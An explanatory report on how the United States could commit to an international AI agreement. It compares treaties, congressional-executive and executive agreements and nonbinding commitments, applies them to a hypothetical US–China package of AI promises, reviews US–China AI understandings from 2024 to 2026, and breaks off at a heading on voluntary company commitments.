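# How the United States could commit to an international AI agreement: legal forms and political prospects

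## The four legal forms a US commitment on AI can take

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, governments promise each other that they will use the technology in certain ways or restrict it. Two governments might agree, for instance, to warn each other of a dangerous incident, or to limit the compute (the processing power, supplied mainly by advanced chips in data centres) that companies may use to train a model. Other governments would especially want a promise from the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are based there, and they would want to know whether it could be enforced and whether it would last. A president can pledge that no American company will train a model above a certain size, even though no statute lets any official stop one. A president can also make a pledge that the government is able to keep, and the next president can cancel it.

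The legal form of a promise, meaning the domestic instrument through which the United States makes it, largely determines how exposed the promise is to either failure. An AI agreement could take four forms. A treaty, in US law, is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent to it. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary act that both houses of Congress pass for it, before or after the negotiations. A statute-anchored executive agreement relies on powers that existing statutes give the president, who seeks no new vote. A nonbinding commitment is a political promise that creates no duty under international law. The sole executive agreement is a limiting case that rests only on the president's powers under the Constitution.

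Legal writers often use "congressional-executive agreement" for statute-anchored agreements too, since Congress authorised both. The distinction matters for an AI agreement because only congressional-executive agreements that lack an existing statutory basis need a new vote in Congress, which may fail.

### Binding abroad, enforceable at home

"Treaty" has a much broader meaning in international law than in US law. It covers any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the states call it at home. A Senate-approved treaty and an executive agreement therefore have the same status under international law, according to a 2026 draft restatement of US foreign relations law on The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog. A foreign government gains no stronger claim under international law by insisting on a two-thirds Senate vote. It may get a commitment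 that lasts longer or that American courts will apply, but those advantages depend on US law.

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explains that a binding agreement creates a duty to observe its terms, responsibility for violating them, and remedies for the injured side, such as reparations or countermeasures. It also notes that international law relies heavily on reciprocity and reputation for enforcement, which is why nonbinding promises often work in much the same way as binding ones. In US practice, whether a text is binding depends mainly on what the parties intended, and they can disagree. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. The State Department advises negotiators who want a nonbinding text to write "should" or "intend to" and to avoid "shall", but agencies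 often ignore this advice. "Shall" appeared in 45 per cent of the more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements collected for the paper.

A promise can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in American courts. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, an overview from Congress's in-house research service, distinguishes self-executing provisions, which have the force of federal law by themselves, from non-self-executing ones, which courts cannot enforce until Congress passes implementing legislation. For example, the International Court of Justice ruled that a group of Mexican prisoners in the United States, including José Medellín, had a right to fresh review of their cases, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United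 States internationally, but held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum displaced Texas's own procedural rules.

Some treaty commitments appear always to need a statute. Lower courts have said this of promises to spend money, create crimes or raise revenue, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point directly. For example, the Senate consented to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and in 1998 Congress passed the act under which federal prosecutors can charge individuals. A treaty that capped training compute would likewise bind the country once in force, but prosecutors could not charge a company with exceeding the cap until Congress had made that a crime.

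Nobody has settled whether Congress has a duty to other countries to pass such legislation. When carrying out the Jay Treaty with Britain required money in 1796, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives had no right to refuse it. James Madison replied that a House obliged to carry every treaty into effect would have no will of its own. No court has decided between them. If Congress never passes the statute, the United States may be in default.

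### From signature to obligation

Most modern treaties do not bind a country when its negotiators sign them. The president sends the signed text to the Senate for its advice and consent, and the Senate may attach reservations that limit what the United States accepts. The president, not the Senate, then decides whether to ratify the treaty, and can ratify it only by accepting the Senate's conditions. Once the governments have exchanged or deposited their ratifications, the treaty can enter into force. This process can take decades. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and the United States ratified it in 1988.

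On 26 May 1972 the United States signed two arms agreements with the Soviet Union, one as a treaty and the other as a congressional-executive agreement, the main alternative. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, went to the Senate. The Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms, meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent one, went to both houses, which approved it by statute within months. Trade agreements are also commonly congressional-executive agreements, including the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the pact with Mexico and Canada that replaced it in 2020. This form gives the House a say, and one act can both approve the agreement and change domestic law to fit it. The act needs only a majority in each house, although 60 senators must normally vote to end debate first, a step called cloture.

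Scholars have argued since the 1940s about whether a president may always use a congressional-executive agreement instead of a treaty, and courts have declined to answer. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that a challenge to NAFTA's form raised a political question that judges should not decide. That leaves the choice to the president and Congress. The State Department's manual lists eight factors for making it, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the effect on state laws, past practice with similar agreements and the preference of Congress. When the Senate consented to several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider agreements that limit US forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties.

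The statute-anchored executive agreement is almost as old as the Constitution. In 1792 Congress authorised the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign post offices, and an agreement with Britain on Canada's mail apparently followed that year. A modern example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which authorises agreements with certain foreign governments on sharing data. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, explain that this form appeals to presidents because Congress's earlier vote counts as full consent, so the president can bind the country before Congress or the public knows the agreement exists. A president can also rely on a treaty the Senate has already approved, as with many arrangements for US bases abroad.

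An executive agreement that relies on a statute is open to dispute when the statute does not expressly authorise it. For the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, the Obama administration cited statutes that gave it the power to carry out the agreement but did not expressly authorise it to make one. Defenders think such statutes are enough if the agreement requires no change in domestic law and Congress has not objected. Critics think the authority to make the agreement must itself come from a constitutional power, a treaty or an act of Congress. The practice continues, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) records agreements for which the State Department cited statutes with no explicit delegation, generally without explaining how it interpreted them. Even if nobody contested its validity, an AI agreement made this way could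 not give agencies any power over companies beyond what the statutes already gave them.

A president who wants a binding agreement but has no statute or treaty to cite must rely on the president's own constitutional powers. The result is called a sole executive agreement. The legal basis is strongest for recognising foreign governments and settling claims. The Litvinov Assignment of 1933, a sole executive agreement, dealt with property claims when the United States recognised the Soviet Union, and the Supreme Court held that it prevailed over state law. But courts have also held that sole executive agreements yield to federal statutes on matters that the Constitution expressly gives to Congress. Presidents still use these agreements for large undertakings. The State Department has cited the president's constitutional powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the agreement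 that set up the multilateral Board of Peace.

A nonbinding commitment needs no approval outside the executive branch, which claims authority to make one on practically any topic. The classic example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises on borders, human rights and much else. Recent examples include the Islamabad memorandum of June 2026 with Iran and a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI. These texts are not law in the United States, but agencies can carry them out with powers they already have, as bank regulators did when they wrote the nonbinding Basel Accords into binding rules.

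### The move away from treaties

In its first 50 years under the Constitution, the United States made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements, according to a count reproduced in The ALI Adviser. Between 1939 and 1989 it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements. Treaties fell from 69 per cent of the total in the first period to less than 6 per cent in the second.

Most of those executive agreements rested at least partly on an act of Congress. Of the agreements the country reached between 1946 and 1972, 88.3 per cent did, while 6.2 per cent rested on treaties and 5.5 per cent on executive authority alone. These figures do not separate agreements that Congress voted on individually from those made under standing statutes, but Hathaway and colleagues describe advance authorisation as the primary form. The figures also count all agreements equally, regardless of importance. Many executive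 agreements are routine, while agreements on mutual defence, extradition, taxation and most arms control have traditionally gone to the Senate.

Even so, presidents have been sending the Senate fewer treaties. Bill Clinton sent about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about five. Trump sent five in total in his first three and a half years, and Biden sent three by the end of 2022. Binding executive agreements have also declined, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. The State Department's published series has 62 for 2022. Nonbinding commitments, meanwhile, have grown. Bradley and colleagues found that they began to outnumber binding agreements between 1989 and 2016, even though the collection of nonbinding texts was incomplete. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in 2015 that the Iran deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty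 anymore."

Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report significant nonbinding commitments to Congress as well as binding ones. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the 311 commitments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 223 (72 per cent) were binding and 88 (28 per cent) were not. The real nonbinding share is surely higher, because the reporting law leaves out most minor instruments and all those under military or intelligence authorities. A government lawyer told Bradley's team that the Defense Department alone concludes "many hundreds and hundreds" a year.

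### How a commitment ends

Nobody seriously disputes that a president can end sole executive agreements and nonbinding commitments alone, because a president can make them alone. President Trump, for example, left the Iran deal in 2018 without asking Congress.

The Constitution has no clause on withdrawing from treaties. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and through the nineteenth century Congress and the president generally shared the decision. In the twentieth century, presidents began withdrawing on their own. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether he had the power to do so. When George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 32 members of Congress sued, and in 2002 a district court also declined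 to decide the question. In 2020, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president. It therefore declared unconstitutional a statute that required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty. That opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts.

When an agreement rests on a statute, the statute may set the terms of exit. The 1948 act under which the United States joined the World Health Organization provides for a year's notice, and the Trump administration followed that rule when it announced the US withdrawal in 2020. If the statute doesn't address exit, the Office of Legal Counsel holds that the president may withdraw without Congress. It took that position on NAFTA in 2018. Some scholars objected that Congress has authority over foreign commerce, but NAFTA was replaced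 before anyone could test the question in court. Congress can also force an exit, as it did in 1986 when it overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the end of an air services agreement with South Africa.

No president can repeal a statute alone, however, and for an AI agreement this may matter more than whether the Senate or both houses approve it. If Congress had written a compute cap into law, a president who withdrew from the agreement would end the duty to the other country, but the cap would stay in force at home until Congress repealed it, unless the statute made the cap end with the agreement. Congress can also override a treaty in American courts, which apply whichever is later, the statute or the self-executing treaty. The United States would still owe its duty to the other country, and would be in breach of it.

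| Legal form | Who approves | Speed | Legal reach | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | Slow, often years | Binding abroad; federal law at home where self-executing, otherwise needs a statute | President alone in modern practice; implementing statutes remain |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses by ordinary act, and the president | Months or more | Binding abroad; the same act can change domestic law | President alone unless the act limits it; scholars dispute this for trade |
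| Statute-anchored executive agreement | President, under existing statutes | Fast | Binding abroad; at home, no further than those statutes go | President, within any limits in the statutes |
| Sole executive agreement | President | Fast | Binding abroad; narrow range of subjects, weak against federal statutes | President, without Congress |
| Nonbinding commitment | President or an agency | Usually fastest | No legal duty abroad and no legal force at home | President, at any time and without legal breach |

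## Sorting the promises in an AI agreement by the US law they need

An AI agreement would probably contain several promises, and they could differ widely in what they require from US law. Negotiators therefore need to consider each promise separately before they choose the agreement's legal form.

Suppose that the United States and China negotiate these six promises:

1. Each government alerts the other to serious AI incidents.
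2. The two governments share the testing of advanced models.
3. Humans keep control of decisions to use major military force.
4. Neither country lets AI chips go to countries outside the agreement.
5. Neither country allows anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of compute.
6. Each country admits inspectors to its data centres.

This example agreement is fictional, but every promise in it has a published source. The two governments themselves announced versions of the first and third in autumn 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted articles covering the other four. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Finke (2026),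 in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar compute cap among NATO's members and China and asks how it should end. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review earlier proposals and recommend compulsory audits for models above a compute threshold.

The law each promise needs depends on what it commits the country to do. If a promise binds only the executive branch, the president can usually carry it out by giving orders. If it compels private firms, officials need power from a statute. If it needs money, the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate it. If it limits armaments, a 1961 statute restricts the legal forms a president may use.

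### Incident alerts

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements match closely, although the White House used President Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Earlier that month, US and Chinese security experts had warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, as reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026).

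A president can staff an incident-reporting channel from existing budgets, and sending alerts does not limit any weapons. But companies run most advanced models, so the government can pass on only what it learns from them. A promise to report the incidents it knows about binds only the executive branch. Promising to report every serious incident within a day would require a law that makes companies tell the government first.

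### Shared model testing

A government institute can test models that companies volunteer and compare methods with Chinese counterparts without any new law, provided that export rules allow it. Scher and colleagues instead propose an international technical body that could require tests of any new model trained within the agreement's limits, and its own officials would run them. No government would get access to another country's models unless the owner agreed. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when they judged the risks unacceptable.

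No US official could enforce such a pause without a statute. The statute would also have to define what counts as failing a test, and the science of testing is still immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing a test's prompts can significantly alter a model's results, so a company that failed could challenge the result in court on that ground.

A joint testing body also costs money. The 2025 draft would fund its technical body through assessed contributions from the members of an executive council, which at first would include only the United States and China. Congress would have to appropriate the American share.

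### Human control of major military force

On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) limits the understanding to major strikes and adds that neither side has explained how it will work. The two countries had already made a joint statement in 2024 about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

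As commander in chief, the president can carry out this promise by ordering the armed forces to comply. The promise requires nothing of private firms and costs little. It is less clear whether it limits armaments.

A provision of the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act, now 22 U.S.C. 2573, forbids action under that act or any other that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Such action is allowed only if the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorises it through "further affirmative legislation". Congress added the words "in a militarily significant manner" in 1994, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

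A president who wants a significant arms limit can therefore use a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement, the form of the 1972 Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union. Congress could also authorise an AI arms limit in advance, a method that the Congressional Research Service (2023) describes, and that statute would probably count as further legislation. An old statute on trade or emergencies that never mentions arms limits probably would not count, because if it did, the provision would restrict almost nothing.

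The provision has two possible gaps. It applies only to steps that "obligate" the United States, so it does not cover a nonbinding commitment. It also refers to action under an act of Congress, so a president might argue that it does not cover a sole executive agreement based on the Constitution. Opponents would answer that Congress plainly meant to stop presidents from acting alone to limit US forces, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and fund those forces.

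A binding promise of human control might need a treaty or new legislation, depending largely on its wording. It restricts how commanders use weapons but not how many or what kinds they can buy, so on one reading it does not limit armaments. On another reading it does, because a weapon designed to fire without human approval loses much of its value once a person has to approve each strike. If an enemy's systems react in seconds, the delay is militarily significant. A rule about nuclear launches would change little if people already make those decisions, but a ban on a whole class of autonomous weapons would almost certainly need a treaty or new legislation. Bessent's broad version is closer to such a ban than a rule about major strikes is.

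### Chip denial to countries outside the agreement

Under the 2025 draft, governments would normally block AI chips and chipmaking equipment from going to countries that had not joined. Keeping this promise would mean compelling private companies, because they sell the chips. But the United States already restricts chip exports to dozens of countries, so officials could keep much of the promise under existing export-control law, though they might need more money for enforcement. The promise does not limit US armaments, since it concerns what other countries can buy.

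The same article of the draft goes much further, however, and forbids any sale of AI chips, even within a member country, unless the international technical body has authorised and tracked it. Another article requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, even within one country. Export controls would not ordinarily cover a sale between two American companies whose chips never leave the country. If negotiators accepted the draft's full wording, a promise that existing law largely supports would instead need a new act of Congress.

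### A cap on training compute

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in training. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scholefield and colleagues found other proposals for regulating training with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. With a lower threshold, the law would have to compel more companies and laboratories.

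Congress would need to make oversized training runs illegal, set penalties, and choose and fund an agency to enforce the ban. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, Congress similarly amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances.

A compute threshold fixed in a statute would soon go out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The draft therefore allows the head of its technical body, in urgent cases, to change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the executive council must approve the change. US courts might not treat such a change as law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions that the Montreal Protocol's members made under the treaty were not law that US courts could enforce. Congress could avoid this problem by letting a US agency revise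 the US threshold by regulation.

The statute would also have to fit the agreement's rules on expiry and withdrawal. Finke recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The 2025 draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A country that leaves must also remove its larger chip clusters from its territory or permanently disable them. Companies own most of those chips in the United States, so the government could keep that promise only if a statute let it take or destroy private property, and it would probably need a very large sum for compensation.

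The cap seems to fall outside section 2573, which covers "Armed Forces or armaments". It limits what civilian companies may train, and a general-purpose model is not a weapon, even if the military might later buy it. Finke compares the cap with nuclear arms treaties, and Scher's team compares it with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but a resemblance to arms control is not enough to bring the cap under section 2573.

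But the draft's cap also binds governments, so the Pentagon could not train a larger model for cyber operations or targeting. If such models gave a decisive advantage in war, senators could reasonably call the limit militarily significant. Exempting military models would remove the legal objection, but each side would then suspect the other of training its best models under the exemption. The dispute matters most if a president tries to make the promise alone. Congress would have to pass an act to bind companies anyway, and that act could expressly authorise any limit on the military.

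### Inspecting private data centres

Inspection raises the most constitutional questions of the six promises. The draft provides for continuous monitoring of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a company's computations to check its declarations. If a member suspected a hidden site and the executive council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. During those hours, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

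The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has applied it to business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court ruled that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace without the owner's consent. Such a warrant is easier to get than a criminal warrant, because officials need only show that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. The amendment would almost certainly cover Chinese inspectors too, since only US law could force an unwilling company to admit them.

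The Supreme Court lets inspectors enter businesses without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which governments have regulated for much longer than AI data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the two resident federal inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant as a precedent, but nuclear plants operate under federal licences. Congress could create a licence for data centres and make inspection a condition of it. This would be easier to defend for a few dozen huge sites than for every start-up or university laboratory with 17 chips.

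Even with a warrant system, the United States would miss the 24-hour deadline and break its promise if a judge refused a warrant, because no international agreement can override the Bill of Rights. A plurality of the Supreme Court made that point in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this conflict by letting a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access. The draft's article on these inspections makes no such allowance.

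The draft could also expose trade secrets. Before any monitored training run, a developer would have to report all its training code and data. The draft requires access to be supervised and logged, and it forbids inspectors to take data away. But it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Each government could therefore obtain the methods of the other country's companies.

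In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. If officials promise confidentiality and then disclose a secret, the government may owe compensation. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can also face prosecution. Physical access to private property might require payment too. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a rule giving union organisers access to farms was a taking, but indicated that ordinary government inspections generally are not. Nobody has tested whether stationing foreign officials permanently in a private building would count as an ordinary inspection.

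An inspection statute would therefore need to cover warrants, compensation, funding, and limits on what inspectors may see and pass on. The State Department could start preparing before Congress passes it, because a provision next to section 2573 lets the secretary of state plan inspection systems for arms control, including how to fund them. The secretary may put them into effect only "as authorized by law". The government could also open its own data centres to inspectors, or those of companies that volunteer, without facing most of these constitutional problems.

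### One agreement or several

The promises in an AI agreement don't all have to take the same legal form. If the president put all six promises of the example agreement into one treaty, incident alerts would have to wait for the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Even then, the compute cap and private inspections would still need a statute from both houses. A single executive agreement would start the alerts quickly, but it would also bind the United States to a cap that nobody could enforce against American companies. If the whole package were nonbinding, no company would have to obey the cap or admit an inspector.

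The alternative is to give each promise, or group of related promises, the legal form it needs. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft, just as separate nuclear treaties set up the international inspection agency and limited the American and Soviet arsenals. They also sketch a sequence that starts with a joint declaration and secure communication channels and adds binding limits on training later.

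Splitting the package is risky when one promise is made in return for another. China might accept inspections only in return for a cap on American companies, and it would feel cheated if the inspections began and Congress then rejected the cap. Negotiators can reduce this risk by linking the documents, for example by having inspections of Chinese sites begin only when the American cap becomes law. But each link delays a promise that could have started sooner, so it makes sense to link only the promises that the two sides are trading for each other. Incident alerts can go ahead alone because they help both countries whatever happens to the rest.

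| Promise | Binds only the executive branch? | Compels private firms? | Needs new money? | Limits armaments? | Legal work required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Yes | Only if companies must report incidents | Little | No | Presidential orders; a statute if reporting is compulsory |
| Shared model testing | Yes, if companies volunteer | Yes, if testing is compulsory | Yes, for a joint body | No | Existing powers for voluntary tests; a statute for compulsory ones; an appropriation for a joint body |
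| Human control of major military force | Yes | No | Little | Depends on the wording | Orders to the armed forces; a treaty or new legislation for a binding, militarily significant limit |
| Chip denial to non-parties | No | Yes | Some, for enforcement | No | Rules under existing export law; a new statute to control domestic sales |
| Training-compute cap | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not for civilian models; arguably for military ones | A statute with a ban, penalties and an adjustable threshold; a treaty or express authorisation for any significant military limit |
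| Data-centre inspection | Only at government sites | Yes, at private sites | Yes | No | A statute on warrants, confidentiality and compensation, with funding |

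## What a nonbinding commitment can carry

Every understanding the United States and China have reached on AI since 2024 appears to be nonbinding. None went to Congress for approval, and the two governments mostly announced them in separate statements. Together they include early versions of two promises in the example agreement: incident alerts and human control of military force.

### How governments mark a text as nonbinding

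Careful drafters of nonbinding documents replace "shall" with "should", call the governments "participants" instead of "parties", and leave out clauses on ratification and entry into force. Some also state that the document creates no legal obligations. The Helsinki Accords did this indirectly, with a statement that the text was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers treaties.

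Careless wording can turn a political text into a binding one. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never intended to make a binding agreement, but in 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments both governments had accepted. The US and Chinese announcements of September 2026 also use the word "agreed", which drafters of nonbinding texts usually avoid. A court would still be unlikely to treat the announcements as a treaty, because each government issued its own unsigned press statement.

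In 2025 the United States told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that it uses nonbinding texts to "memorialize shared understandings, make political commitments, or advance cooperation" where it sees no need for legal duties, the Congressional Research Service reports. Technology memoranda with allies are one example. With China, a nonbinding text on AI could name the offices at each end of an incident channel and define a serious incident, so that each side knows when to expect a call.

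A nonbinding commitment could also prompt another country to take similar steps. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, and called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. This worked without a treaty because each government owned the weapons and could order them moved. A cap on training compute is different because private companies own most of the American computers it would cover.

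### The US–China understandings, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive, but the talks produced no joint statement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) partly blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade and politics.

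That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping both declared that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Each government stated the commitment in its own account of the meeting, in closely matching words. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was not a formal agreement, because neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce a policy each already favoured.

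A promise to keep talking was less effective. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round of AI talks. They had still not formally discussed AI risks again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* notes, though neither government had broken a legal duty.

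Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the talks, but the published US summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and soybeans and does not mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" on best practices for keeping advanced models away from nonstate actors. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar gap across the whole summit, with both governments claiming stability but meaning different things by it.

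China and the United States held their first meeting under the new AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House said that the countries had "established" a dialogue and would meet again "by November 2026", while China's State Council said that they had agreed to establish one and would meet "in November 2026".

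The two governments' accounts also differ on what they agreed to call the technology. The White House said that both sides would use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese announcement calls it AI throughout. This difference matters much less than a similar disagreement over the word "incident" would, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

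Some of this may be in an unpublished document. Shortly before the state visit, Bessent reportedly said that a framework for the dialogue was on paper, but the source is an investment blog post (Mark 2026, *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper*). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, also called for more detail. It argued that the channel must not remain a verbal arrangement and that it needs rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what follows if a government fails to report.

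Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the most recent understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Lawder and Chiacu reported that he described it in several ways in one television interview. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first could cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not.

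China's official account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains no military pledge. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own view, although it records that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. China may have accepted the military understanding privately, but no one could hold it to Bessent's version on the basis of its public words.

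It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said that it would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. By early December, there seems to have been no public report that it was held.

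| Understanding | US account | Chinese account | Joint written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in closely matching words | No signed text; parallel statements |
| Restarting talks, May 2026 | Not in the fact sheet; Bessent described a protocol on best practices | Agreement to hold a dialogue between governments | None public |
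| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue, next exchange by November | "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November | None public; Bessent reportedly said a framework was on paper |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: AI must stay under human control; no military pledge | None public |

### What the executive branch must report to Congress

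Congress does not vote on these understandings, but it has a right to see some of them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the State Department to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. Congress amended the act in 2022 to cover some nonbinding texts too. Each month the department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts finalised the previous month, with the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them at least every 120 days.

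A nonbinding text qualifies if it involves a foreign government, international organisation or other foreign entity and meets one of two tests. Either it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or senior minority member of one of the foreign affairs committees has written to the secretary of state about it. The exemption for texts made under military or intelligence authorities is large. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway.

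Any written framework for the incident channel would probably qualify. Under its rules, the department considers whether a text is important to relations with another country and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. If both governments finalised such a text in September and it took effect at once, the department had to send it to Congress in October and must publish it by late January 2027, unless an exemption applies.

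The understanding on military AI is a harder case because it may be only oral. The act requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements but has no such explicit rule for nonbinding ones, and courts might treat that omission as deliberate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The subject alone would not exempt the understanding, because the department has already reported a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI, citing the president's constitutional authority over diplomacy.

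Members of Congress can still ask for the text of an arrangement, though the department can provide only what was written down. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used the act to demand the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The department then handed over the diplomatic notes.

The department has often reported late. Nixon recounts that the 2026 GAO audit found that nearly a third of the commitments it covered reached Congress after the deadline. One agreement from early November 2024 arrived at the end of March 2025. The department also missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time, and it spread the information across four web pages with no way to search by country. It gave the same general statement about the president's authority for every nonbinding text.

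The department faces little penalty for reporting agreements to Congress late. Congress has twice cut off money for carrying out unreported agreements, but each time the funds became available again once Congress received the text. Nixon proposes making the cut-off automatic, so that Congress would have to vote to lift it. Even then, Congress would gain only information, and a nonbinding AI commitment could be in operation for weeks before any member read it.

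### Using voluntary company commitments

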